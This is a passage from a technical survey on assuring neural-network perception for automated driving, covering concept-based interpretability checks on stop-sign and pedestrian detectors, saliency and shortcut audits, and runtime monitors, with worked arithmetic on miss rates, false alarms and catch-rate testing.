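Schwalbe and Schels tried the first four steps on a small classifier that was 98.2% accurate on 15 classes of German traffic sign. Their concepts were the digits on speed-limit signs. The predictor took as input a window of 3 by 4 positions in the third convolutional layer, because a smaller window might cover only part of a digit, and the lower halves of a "3" and a "5" look the same.

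The best set IoU for the digit "3" was 0.473, averaged over ten runs. The researchers first trained the predictor to tell windows with the digit from windows without it, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then trained it to locate the digit, using binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, as the loss function. Without the pretraining, binary cross-entropy gave a set IoU of 0.094. A loss based directly on set IoU gave 0.264 with pretraining and 0.325 without it.

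If the predicted and true areas are equally large, a score of 0.473 means they share about 64% of their area. But the score pools all the images, so it could also come from a predictor that marks the digit perfectly in 47% of images and marks nothing in the rest. A reviewer should ask for each image's score.

A reviewer could conclude from the score of 0.473 that this layer contains information about where the "3" is, which a linear predictor can partly recover. The score of 0.094 came from the same layer of the same network, so a low score may only mean that the predictor was badly trained. A low score alone does not justify reporting that a network lacks a concept.

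The result also does not show that the network recognises digits as such. The 30 km/h sign is the only speed limit sign in the German benchmark that contains a "3", and the digit is always in the same place, so a predictor that responded to the whole sign could also locate the digit. A digit that appears on several signs would be a better test. Schwalbe and Schels also describe the directional derivative but report no measurements of it, so they do not show whether the classifier's output depends on the "3" at all.

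### Predictors that learn the wrong concept

Many researchers call the direction the predictor learns a concept activation vector (CAV), and they score the predictor by how often it correctly classifies whole images as containing the concept or not. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that high accuracy can be weak evidence that the CAV represents the intended concept.

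Researchers trained predictors for 148 concepts, such as "horse", on the activations of a standard image classifier. For each concept, they then collected images that the predictor had wrongly flagged, which for "horse" might show fields and fences, and trained a second predictor to recognise those. The second predictor was trained without any examples of the concept, yet it detected the concept with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The two predictors' directions in the activations were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical). The directions for "sink" and "toilet", different objects found in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

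A predictor can also learn a shortcut, which makes the directional derivative misleading. In the example with two activations, suppose that octagons and junctions usually appear together in the labelled images and the "octagon" predictor ends up with w = (0.8, 0.6). The measured influence is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.88. We would conclude that the octagon matters a great deal, although 1.8 of the 1.88 comes from the junction.

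Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend scores that are harder to do well on by accident, including how well the predictor locates the concept in the image. This supports Schwalbe and Schels's use of set IoU rather than plain accuracy. For the stop-sign detector, the labelled images should also include octagons away from junctions and junctions without stop signs.

### Turning concepts into rules

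Once engineers have predictors for several concepts, they can check whether the network's outputs are consistent with them. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If the activations at a pixel encode an arm, the detector should report a person there.

Their rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In one version, the truth of "if A, then B" is

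1 − A + A × B

If the predictor gives a pixel 0.9 for "arm" and the detector gives it 0.1 for "person", the rule's truth value at that pixel is 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19. This low value is a sign that the detector may have missed someone.

They applied the rule to two detectors that can detect pedestrians, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, with predictors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. The predictors were mostly weak. With the best thresholds, set IoU for Mask R-CNN ranged from 0.184 for wrists to 0.436 for eyes, and EfficientDet scored lower on every body part.

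The rule still found real errors. At one setting, at least 95% of its alarms for EfficientDet were correct, but it caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. At another, it caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. An alarm on every image might do almost as well as this second setting, because the published scores are consistent with nearly 60% of EfficientDet's images being faulty. The AUC for picking out faulty images was at most 0.696 for EfficientDet and 0.632 for Mask R-CNN, only a little better than guessing.

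The individual cases were more useful than the totals. In the images that broke the rule most badly, Schwalbe and colleagues found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. A team can respond to such findings by collecting more images of these kinds.

The rule also gives each network an overall consistency score, about 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet. However, an "if" rule is automatically true wherever its condition is false, and most pixels contain no body part, so a network that encoded no body parts could get a perfect score of 1. Consistency scores therefore mean little without evidence that the network represents the concepts.

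*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for small image changes that break rules about stop signs: whatever is red and octagonal is a stop sign, and whatever is not octagonal is not one. The search would use the same attacks that test robustness. It could find an image that the network still labels "stop sign" although its activations no longer encode an octagon. An ordinary attack would miss this image because the label is correct. The paper reports no experiments, and Dankworth and Schwalbe acknowledge that attacks can also fool the predictors added to read concepts from the activations. A broken rule may therefore reveal a fault in the added predictor rather than in the detector.

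Rules can also be wrong. Hawkins requires the detector to find signs that are up to half hidden, but a sign half hidden by a branch may not look octagonal. A network that strictly followed the second rule would then fail to detect a real stop sign. Similarly, a rule that people have two visible legs is wrong for some people.

Engineers can also extract rules from the network. Schwalbe used concept predictors to build a simpler, readable model that imitates the network's answers. Even if the readable model agrees with the detector on 99% of signs, the 1% on which they differ is five times the permitted miss rate of 1 in 500, so all of the dangerous misses could be among the signs that the readable model doesn't account for.

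### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced an output. It needs no concept labels, so teams often try it first. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. If the map for a stop sign highlights the junction behind the sign, the team has a reason to investigate.

A saliency map that highlights a stop sign may not show what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. These two methods mostly traced edges in the image, which would make a stop sign stand out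 whatever the network had learned.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because even an accurate map shows only where the influential pixels are, not what about them matters. If the map highlights a stop sign, the network could be responding to the sign's shape, its colour or a manufacturer's sticker in the corner.

### Training a network to use the right concepts

If the team knows which concepts the network should use, it can try to enforce them. Schwalbe and Schels propose retraining the network, either on examples that break the concept rules or with a penalty for breaking them. Feifel built the concept of body parts into a pedestrian detector from the start, by training it to give similar activations to examples of the same body part and clearly different ones to different parts. Feifel trained the detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and found that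 it adapted to real streets.

Training may improve the explanation of a network's behaviour but fail to change the behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by planting shortcuts in images. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a cue that usually matched the type of garment: a coloured square in the corner, a certain kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared training methods that use a mask of the garment, measuring accuracy on images where the cue was random.

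Methods that pushed the saliency map onto the garment raised the share of the map that fell there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that changed the training images, mainly by removing everything but the garment, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They worked best against the coloured square and strongly matched backgrounds. They helped much less against the tint, because it also covers the garment and so remains when the background is removed.

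A team therefore can't train a network to produce sensible maps and then use those maps in a safety argument as evidence that the network works sensibly. Like verification images that developers have used for tuning, the maps would no longer be an independent check. The team would need other evidence, such as tests with the shortcut removed.

### Splitting the network at readable layers

Engineers could use the same concepts to divide a large network into parts that they can assess separately, as Schwalbe and Schels recommend. For the stop-sign detector, one part might find octagons, red areas and lettering, and another might use these to decide whether there is a stop sign.

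This works only if the activations labelled "lettering" carry information about the lettering and little else. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, found that modern image networks often violate this assumption. They tried to predict features of one part of a bird, such as the head, from a large pretrained network's activations at the position of another part, such as the wing. Activations from the wrong part were almost as informative as those from the right one. Some of this is expected because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated, so the researchers compared the result with a version in which no information could leak between parts. They found that leakage explained much of the wrong part's predictive power.

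In a divided stop-sign detector, the "lettering" activations could therefore also carry information about the octagon or even the junction, and the second piece could use it without anyone noticing. Testing each piece separately would then not be valid, even though the division would look clean on a diagram.

Aniraj and colleagues prevent leakage by separating the parts earlier. A first stage finds the parts, and a second stage goes back to the original image and processes each part's pixels separately, so that nothing outside the part can affect its representation. This gives a much better basis for a modular argument. It also discards context, which the detector may need when a sign is small or half hidden, so the team would have to measure how many more signs the detector misses as a result.

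### Looking for concepts that nobody chose

All the methods based on chosen concepts miss any concept the team did not think to test. If the team tests for octagons, red faces and lettering, it will learn nothing about junctions. Several tools from 2025 and 2026 instead examine the network's components and try to identify what each one responds to.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for automatically examining what a network's neurons represent. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate it most. A second network, trained on images paired with text, maps these patches to a position in a space that also contains words, so engineers can search the neurons by typing "palm tree", for example. A separate score measures how much each neuron contributes to a given output.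 Engineers sort the important neurons into valid, spurious and unexplained, and inspect the unexplained ones by hand.

A widely used image classifier relied partly on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people to identify the class "ox". Dreyer and colleagues generated images that contained these features but no ox. When the images contained only one of the features, their "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from those of real oxen. When they contained all three, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the images. The researchers audited 26 more classes and found that all of them used spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel".

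Neurons are awkward units for such an audit because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations a from a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the layer, and each f is the strength of that direction in the current image. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or strength of active features. People or software then have to label the features, as with neurons.

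*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tests such features by switching off those linked to one group of classes and checking that the network still recognizes the other classes. The researchers also planned a test on photographs in which water birds usually appear over water, but dropped it because their three networks did not seem to have learned to use the background as a shortcut, so there was nothing to remove. A team can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. For example, it could train a copy of the stop-sign detector on images in which every stop sign has a small yellow square beside it, then check whether the audit finds the square. If the audit misses it, a failure to find other shortcuts is poor evidence that there are none.

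Other recent tools also search without a list of suspects:

- *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) finds likely shortcuts in a finished network without any labels for them. Suppressing the directions it found substantially improved accuracy on the worst-served group of images in two of three standard benchmarks.
- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts in one layer feed those in later layers, and looks for links to concepts that rarely accompany the object in unbiased images.
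- *SPELUNKA* (2026) examines networks that retrieve images from a text query. For "person", its list of suspicious features included smiling and white shirts.
- *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) changes internal features to generate new test images, and a vision-language model judges whether each change should matter to the task.

With these tools, another network chooses the concepts instead of the safety team. If that network has no good concept of a faded retroreflective coating, it may label a neuron that responds to one "red" or leave the neuron unexplained. The unexplained neurons are therefore an important part of an audit report, and a reviewer should check how much they contribute to the output.

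### Interventions

To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the output changes. They can make this change in two places.

The team can make the change in the image, either by photographing the same sign with and without a lorry blocking the view of the junction or by editing the junction out. If the detector misses 2 of 1,000 signs with the junction visible and 40 with it hidden, it almost certainly depends on the junction. Real photographs are better where the team can get them, since editing may leave traces that affect the detector.

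The other place is inside the network. If w has length 1, engineers can remove its direction from the activations:

new a = a − (a · w) × w

They then compare the misses before and after the removal. They should also remove random directions as a control, because the later layers may never have received activations like the altered ones, so almost any large change could cause errors.

After changing a network's internals, it is necessary to check the effect on images, as Dreyer and colleagues' audit of a melanoma detector illustrates. Besides the lesion, the detector relied on reddish skin, plasters and rulers. They switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer, which they had linked to such features. Accuracy on clean images of melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20%. The detector depended on these features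 almost as much as before, presumably because other neurons also carried the information. Retraining on images with artificial plasters, rulers and tints worked much better.

A team that had stopped after switching off the neurons could have truthfully reported that it had found and removed every component labelled "red skin". But red skin would still have affected the diagnosis, and that effect is what matters for safety.

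### Finding faults or supporting a claim

There is a strong case for using all these methods to find faults. A suspicious neuron, a broken rule or an odd saliency map is only a lead, but the team can check it by testing the network on ordinary images. If the lead is wrong, the team has lost some time. The concept predictors are imperfect and nobody knows what set IoU is good enough, but this matters little because the evidence is the failure confirmed on those images.

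Using the methods to support a claim is more ambitious. In Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, Wojciech Samek, one of the designers of SemanticLens, compares a network to an Airbus with over four million parts. Aircraft engineers have to understand and document what each part does, and Samek argues that networks are hard to validate because we lack this knowledge about their neurons. His argument has some merit, since tests cover a limited number of images, and knowing that a detector relies on the sign itself would be a good reason to expect similar results on other streets.

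Unlike an aircraft part, a neuron has no specification written in advance that engineers can test it against. It gets its label after training, from the images that activate it most, and it may do something else on all the others. There is also no accepted threshold for any of the scores. A rule that every important neuron must encode a valid concept would have rejected the classifier on all 26 audited classes. That rule might be too strict, since some context is legitimate. For example, a pole under a red octagon is a good reason to think the octagon is a road sign.

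A narrower claim is easier to support, such as "hiding the junction does not raise the overall miss rate above the level the safety requirement permits". The broader claim that "the detector represents stop signs sensibly" has no clear test. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of signs when the junction is visible, and the junction is hidden in 10% of encounters. If it misses 0.15% of signs when the junction is hidden, the overall miss rate is 0.105%, and the team can accept the detector's dependence on the junction. If it misses 2%, the overall rate is 0.29%, which exceeds the 0.2% target even if the network's activations encode the octagon perfectly.

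## Detecting failures in operation

The claim about failure detection (G3) is that a car can be acceptably safe even if its detector misses 2% of signs when a lorry hides the junction, as long as something else catches those misses in time. This claim depends mainly on runtime monitors, which check the network in operation and raise an alarm when the car should not rely on the network's output.

### What the claim has to state

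The claim "The car has a monitor" is too vague to support or dispute. A better claim for the stop-sign detector would be: "Within the ODD, in at least 90% of the approaches in which the detector would miss a stop sign on the car's path, the monitor raises an alarm at least 36 metres before the stop line, and the car then stops safely." A reviewer can ask for evidence for each part, including the safe stop, because an alarm does not itself stop the car.

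A car at 50 km/h needs about 36 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at a gentle 3 m/s². It travels 4 metres before it begins to brake and 32 metres while braking. If the monitor needs ten frames of evidence at 10 frames per second, the car covers another 14 metres, so the evidence has to start about 50 metres from the line.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, report median warning times of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds for a monitor that predicts collisions of a simulated car. A gentle stop from 50 km/h needs 2.6 seconds of warning. With a median of 2.8 seconds, nearly half of the warnings could come too late for a gentle stop, so a reviewer should ask for the shortest warning times as well as the median.

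Monitors differ mainly in what they check:

| What the monitor checks | Example for the stop-sign detector | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Visibility is below the permitted limit | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| The activations | They are unlike those for correctly recognised signs | Errors with normal-looking activations |
| The output | The detector's confidence is low | Confident errors |
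| Consistency over time | A sign disappears between two frames | Signs that the detector never reported |
| An independent source | The map shows a sign that the detector does not report | Signs that both sources miss |

### Checking the input

The simplest input monitor checks whether the car is still inside its ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for automated valet parking. They traced each hazard back to conditions such as fog, rain and poor light, and gave each condition measurable limits, such as visibility below 60 metres for the thickest level of fog. In operation, a Bayesian network (a model of how the probabilities of linked events depend on one another) combines the measured conditions with evidence about the data and the detector to estimate how likely the detector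 is to work.

Setting a monitor's limits in physical units lets a team connect the monitor to other evidence. The haze tests for the stop-sign detector support detection at 80 metres only when visibility is at least 346 metres. A monitor that measured only the fog level could not apply that limit, because the middle level covers visibility from 244 to 805 metres.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used simulated drives to learn more detailed limits. One pair of learned rules, for fast driving in heavy rain, permits operation when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and forbids it when visibility is better. The rules presumably reflect a chance pattern in the simulations. An engineer can spot the mistake by reading them, which is a considerable advantage over a monitor that is itself a neural network.

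Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, even when the operating conditions are permitted. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple version for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They calculated the brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) of each training image. The monitor rejects a new image if any of these four values is more extreme than in all but a small share of the training images, for instance 1%.

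If the monitor cut off 1% at each end of each range, it would reject at most 8% of images like those in training. It rejected 19% of the test images, which suggests that the 79 runways in the test looked different from the 22 in the training set.

### Checking the activations

An image can have ordinary brightness and colour and still confuse the network. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, therefore compare the network's activations with those for the training images:

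1. Run the new image through the network and record the activations in every layer.
2. In each layer, find the k training images with the most similar activations.
3. Count how many of these neighbours have a different label from the one the network chose.
4. Compare the count with those for a separate set of labelled images. The credibility of the answer is the share of those images with a count at least as high.

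If the car finds the 20 training images with the most similar activations in each of five layers, an answer of "stop sign" has 100 neighbours. Suppose 40 of them show other signs. If only 3% of the images held out from training have a count of 40 or more, the answer has a credibility of 3%. On distorted images and on classes absent from training, Papernot and McDaniel found credibility below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. But the car has to store activations for the training images and search them for every new image.

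Dario and colleagues used a method for runway detection that needs less computation. They collected the last-layer values for correct detections, sorted them into clusters and recorded the minimum and maximum of each value in each cluster. These limits form a box around the cluster, and a detection whose values fall outside every box triggers an alarm.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check. Engineers first establish which internal features the network's output relies on, then discard any output for which those features are absent. For example, a stop-sign detection would be discarded if the features for an octagon and lettering were both absent. The method requires establishing what each feature represents, which is difficult, but it could reject an answer even when the network is confident and the image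 looks normal.

### Confidence, calibration and ensembles

The most common monitor rejects outputs with low confidence. A classifier gives each label a score z and usually converts the scores to confidences with the softmax function:

confidence in label j = e^(z_j) / (sum of e^(z_p) over all labels p)

If a network gives "stop" a score of 5, "no entry" a 2 and "speed limit" a 1, its confidence in "stop" is 94%. The confidences always add up to 100%, even when the image shows none of the three signs, so the network can classify a red advertisement as one of them with high confidence. Papernot and McDaniel note that networks are often more confident in their wrong answers on adversarial images than in their right answers on the originals.

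A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. Testers usually group outputs by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of outputs in the group × |share correct − average confidence|)

Calibration is useful when another component treats the confidence as a probability, for instance to combine it with a map, but it does not make confidence a good monitor for errors. A network that gives every output 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet no confidence threshold separates its errors from its correct answers.

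The usual way to fix poor calibration is to divide all the scores by a constant. With two labels that score 4 and 1, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. But with only two labels, this never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, so once the team adjusts the threshold to match, the monitor catches the same errors as before.

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree. Developers train perhaps five networks from different starting weights, and the system runs them all on each image and raises an alarm when their answers differ. Running five networks takes five times the computation of running one, and networks trained on the same images may still agree on a wrong answer.

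Monitors that examine individual detections cannot catch missed signs, because without a detection there is no confidence to check. In the runway test, every image contained a runway, so an empty output would be suspicious. But most frames of a street contain no stop sign, so an empty output is normal there. A monitor for missed signs therefore has to examine the whole frame, earlier frames or another source of information.

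### Checking consistency over time

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule requiring a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator to report anyone within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Software turned the rule into a monitor that used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. In one case, low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished.

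In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden people, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. This is encouraging, but with only 31 failures the true catch rate could be from about 79% to 99%. The test was also favourable to the monitor, because a failure meant that the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The 30-metre limit is also short, since a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.2 seconds and a gentle stop needs 2.6 seconds.

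In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a statue. The rule can be checked in a simulator, which has the true labels, but a car without them would need a substitute, such as an alarm when an object labelled a statue moves.

The same idea works with internal representations. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image. In one example, reference images show a robot's gripper before it grasps an object, and each new image must stay within a distance of 0.409 of the nearest reference. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the fourth triggers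 the alarm, as the gripper closes on the object. The threshold can be set by conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeability.

*TRIM* (2026) looks for missed objects by tracking simple statistics of a lidar detector's activations from frame to frame. It outperformed a matched monitor that used single frames, but the paper presents it as a lightweight supporting signal, not a safety mechanism by itself.

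### Independent sensors and simpler checkers

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares several perception systems in the same vehicle. Within a safety zone around the car, a majority of the systems must confirm any object that one of them reports. Limiting the check to this zone reduces needless alerts, because the systems often disagree about distant objects that do not matter yet. With three systems, the monitor raises an alert if only one reports a pedestrian, but not if all three miss the pedestrian, because there is then no object to confirm.

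A checker can also be much simpler than the network. A radar can check whether the road ahead is clear without classifying anything, and a short program can check whether the detector reports a sign where the map shows one. Engineers can verify both largely by conventional methods. But no simple program can recognise an unmapped stop sign in an image.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose the detector fails in 1,000 of a million encounters, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good outputs. The monitor catches 900 failures and misses 100, which reduces the rate of undetected failures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are real.

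| Failures per million encounters | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the last row, the improved detector fails a tenth as often, but the same monitor raises almost as many alarms, so people have even less reason to take them seriously.

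The example fleet of 1,000 cars meets a million stop signs in 50 days, so each car would raise a needless alarm about every five days. That may be tolerable if the car only slows slightly, but not if it stops in the road and waits for help.

A reviewer should also check the unit of the false alarm rate. Cheng and colleagues measure their monitor's catch rate at a false alarm rate of 5% per frame. At 10 frames per second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. The alarms probably come in clusters. The car could wait for several in a row before reacting, but this would use up some of the warning time.

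The team has to test the monitor's catch rate separately, and this takes more encounters when the detector is good because it rarely fails. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures, the team needs 29 independent failures, and the monitor has to catch all of them. If the detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting that many failures takes about 29,000 encounters. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 failures, or about 299,000 encounters. Artificial failures are easier to produce, but the team then has to show that the monitor catches real ones equally often.

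### When stopping is a hazard

A monitor can cause crashes as well as prevent them, because needless braking can lead to a rear-end collision. Suppose one missed sign in 100 leads to a crash, and one needless emergency stop in 1,000 does. The monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would prevent 9 crashes in a million encounters and cause 10. If the car slowed gently instead, and only one needless slowdown in 100,000 led to a crash, the monitor would cause 0.1 crashes. It would still prevent most of the 9 if the alarms came early enough for the car to slow gently.

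Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they built a one-second delay before hard braking into the car that crashed in Tempe.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution and calls for interventions that change the system's normal behaviour as little as possible. Yang and Wang list three responses: a controlled stop, a switch to a backup component, and continuing at lower speed with larger gaps. The right choice depends on the situation. Stopping is reasonable in a car park but dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway. An aircraft that loses sight of the runway can't stop, but it can break off the landing and try again while it has fuel.

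### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors together, which few other groups have done. They combined the checks on image properties and activations with an ODD monitor that compares the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach path. The detector was a small network that got 20.2% of the 2,212 test images wrong by a strict standard.

They measured three quantities as shares of all images: safety gain (wrong outputs that the monitor rejects), residual hazard (wrong outputs that it accepts) and availability cost (correct outputs that it rejects). With all three monitors, these were 0.097, 0.105 and 0.311. The monitors thus removed about half of the errors but also rejected nearly a third of all images needlessly. The same results can be expressed in another way:

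| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach path (ODD) | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. The approach-path and image-property monitors did barely better than random rejection, while the activation monitor did nearly twice as well. Even with all three monitors, an accepted output was almost as likely to be wrong as an output with no monitor, so the safety gain comes mostly from using the detector less often.

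Dario and colleagues then added noise, blur, fog and excess brightness to the images. In the thickest fog, the image-property monitor rejected 95% of images, which in effect switched the detector off, a sensible response to conditions outside the ODD. But under moderate frosted-glass blur, it rejected only 19% of images and caught 16% of the errors, slightly fewer than random rejection would catch. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

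### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The image-property monitor did poorly on ordinary images because unusual images are not the same as errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argued for this distinction when much of the research on monitors tested only whether they recognised unfamiliar images. If a network handles an unfamiliar image correctly, rejecting the image reduces availability. A network can also fail on an image much like those in training, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not raise an alarm. In one of the paper's examples, a network classified 80% of artificially brightened images correctly, compared with 94% of the originals, so it is unclear whether a monitor should reject the brightened images.

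Fifty-four experiments simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, using two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when those images showed entirely new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more with altered images and adversarial attacks.

The 7% depends on the mix of images and would probably be much higher on a road. The experiments mixed many unfamiliar images with familiar ones, so most errors came from the unfamiliar ones. If only 300 of the stop-sign detector's 1,000 failures involved unfamiliar images, a perfect OOD detector would miss the other 700.

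Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by whether they catch the network's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from several research fields on that basis, using a benchmark called FD-Shifts. The benchmark covered new classes, altered images and new varieties of known classes. Each method's score was the error rate among the images it accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds. Softmax confidence, the baseline that most of the other methods were designed to improve on, performed best overall.

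### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work largely supports that result. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple scores based on the network's probabilities were best at catching misclassifications in both older and newer types of image network. For recognising unfamiliar images, the best method depended on the network and on how much the images differed from those used in training.

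They also predicted a shortlist of good methods using only measurements of the trained network. These shortlists came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than always using the strongest single method. However, the comparison is based on the best method in each shortlist, and a team would still have to find out which one that is.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why a classifier's activations and confidence are unreliable signs that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so a stop-sign detector that has learned "red and roughly round" could treat a red balloon as familiar. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, its activations for the two overlapped,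 and a standard distance measure separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger models, more data and ensembles did not remove the underlying problem.

Retraining can also change how well a monitor works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same design but different training methods and found that accuracy did not reliably indicate how well OOD detection worked. A team that retrains the stop-sign detector still has to test the monitor again, even if the detector's miss rate improves.

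Using two scores seems to work better than using one. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts an output only if it passes a threshold on both scores, one for how familiar the image is and one for how trustworthy the answer is. This helped considerably with very unfamiliar images but only marginally with those close to the training classes, which are harder to detect and probably more common on roads. The paper's main performance measure also uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. A team has to fix its thresholds in advance, so it should expect a smaller gain.

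Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information that confidence leaves out. Confidence is a single number computed from hundreds of activations, so many changes in the activations hardly affect it. Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 main directions of variation from the last-layer activations. It then measures how far the remainder lies from those of correctly classified training images with the same label. It converts both the distance and the confidence to percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

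score = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

With a weight w of 0.8, CANARY gives a score of −0.87 to an output with percentiles of 0.90 for confidence and 0.02 for typicality. An output with percentiles of 0.60 and 0.50 scores −0.55, so CANARY rates it as more trustworthy despite its lower confidence.

CANARY matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered data, and the three exceptions were negligible. The gains were often small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network. They were largest for networks with poor confidence scores and for natural changes in the images. This is good evidence that adding the second signal does little harm, but it doesn't show that the signal catches most confident errors. These studies also concern classification, so they don't show how to detect a sign that the detector never reported.

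### Shared causes

A monitor trained on the same data as the detector can fail for the same reasons. If that data contains no snow-covered stop signs, the detector may miss one and the monitor may not flag the error.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures of the kinds in its training data and 10% of failures of new kinds. It would catch over 90% of the failures in test data where few were of new kinds. If 400 of 1,000 failures on the road were of new kinds, it would catch 610 and miss 390, almost four times as many as the team expected. The team can detect this problem before release by withholding whole kinds of failure, such as every case involving snow, from the monitor's training and measuring the catch rate on those separately.

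Ensembles have the same weakness. If three networks each miss one sign in 1,000, and half of those misses come from a gap in their shared training data, all three miss the same sign about once in 2,000 encounters, instead of the once in a billion expected if their misses were independent.

Cheng and colleagues try to reduce such gaps by using the monitor's errors to guide a search for new simulated scenarios, then retraining the monitor on them. On dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, this improved a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 13.2 points more than other ways of choosing scenarios did. But the search can find only situations that the simulator can produce.

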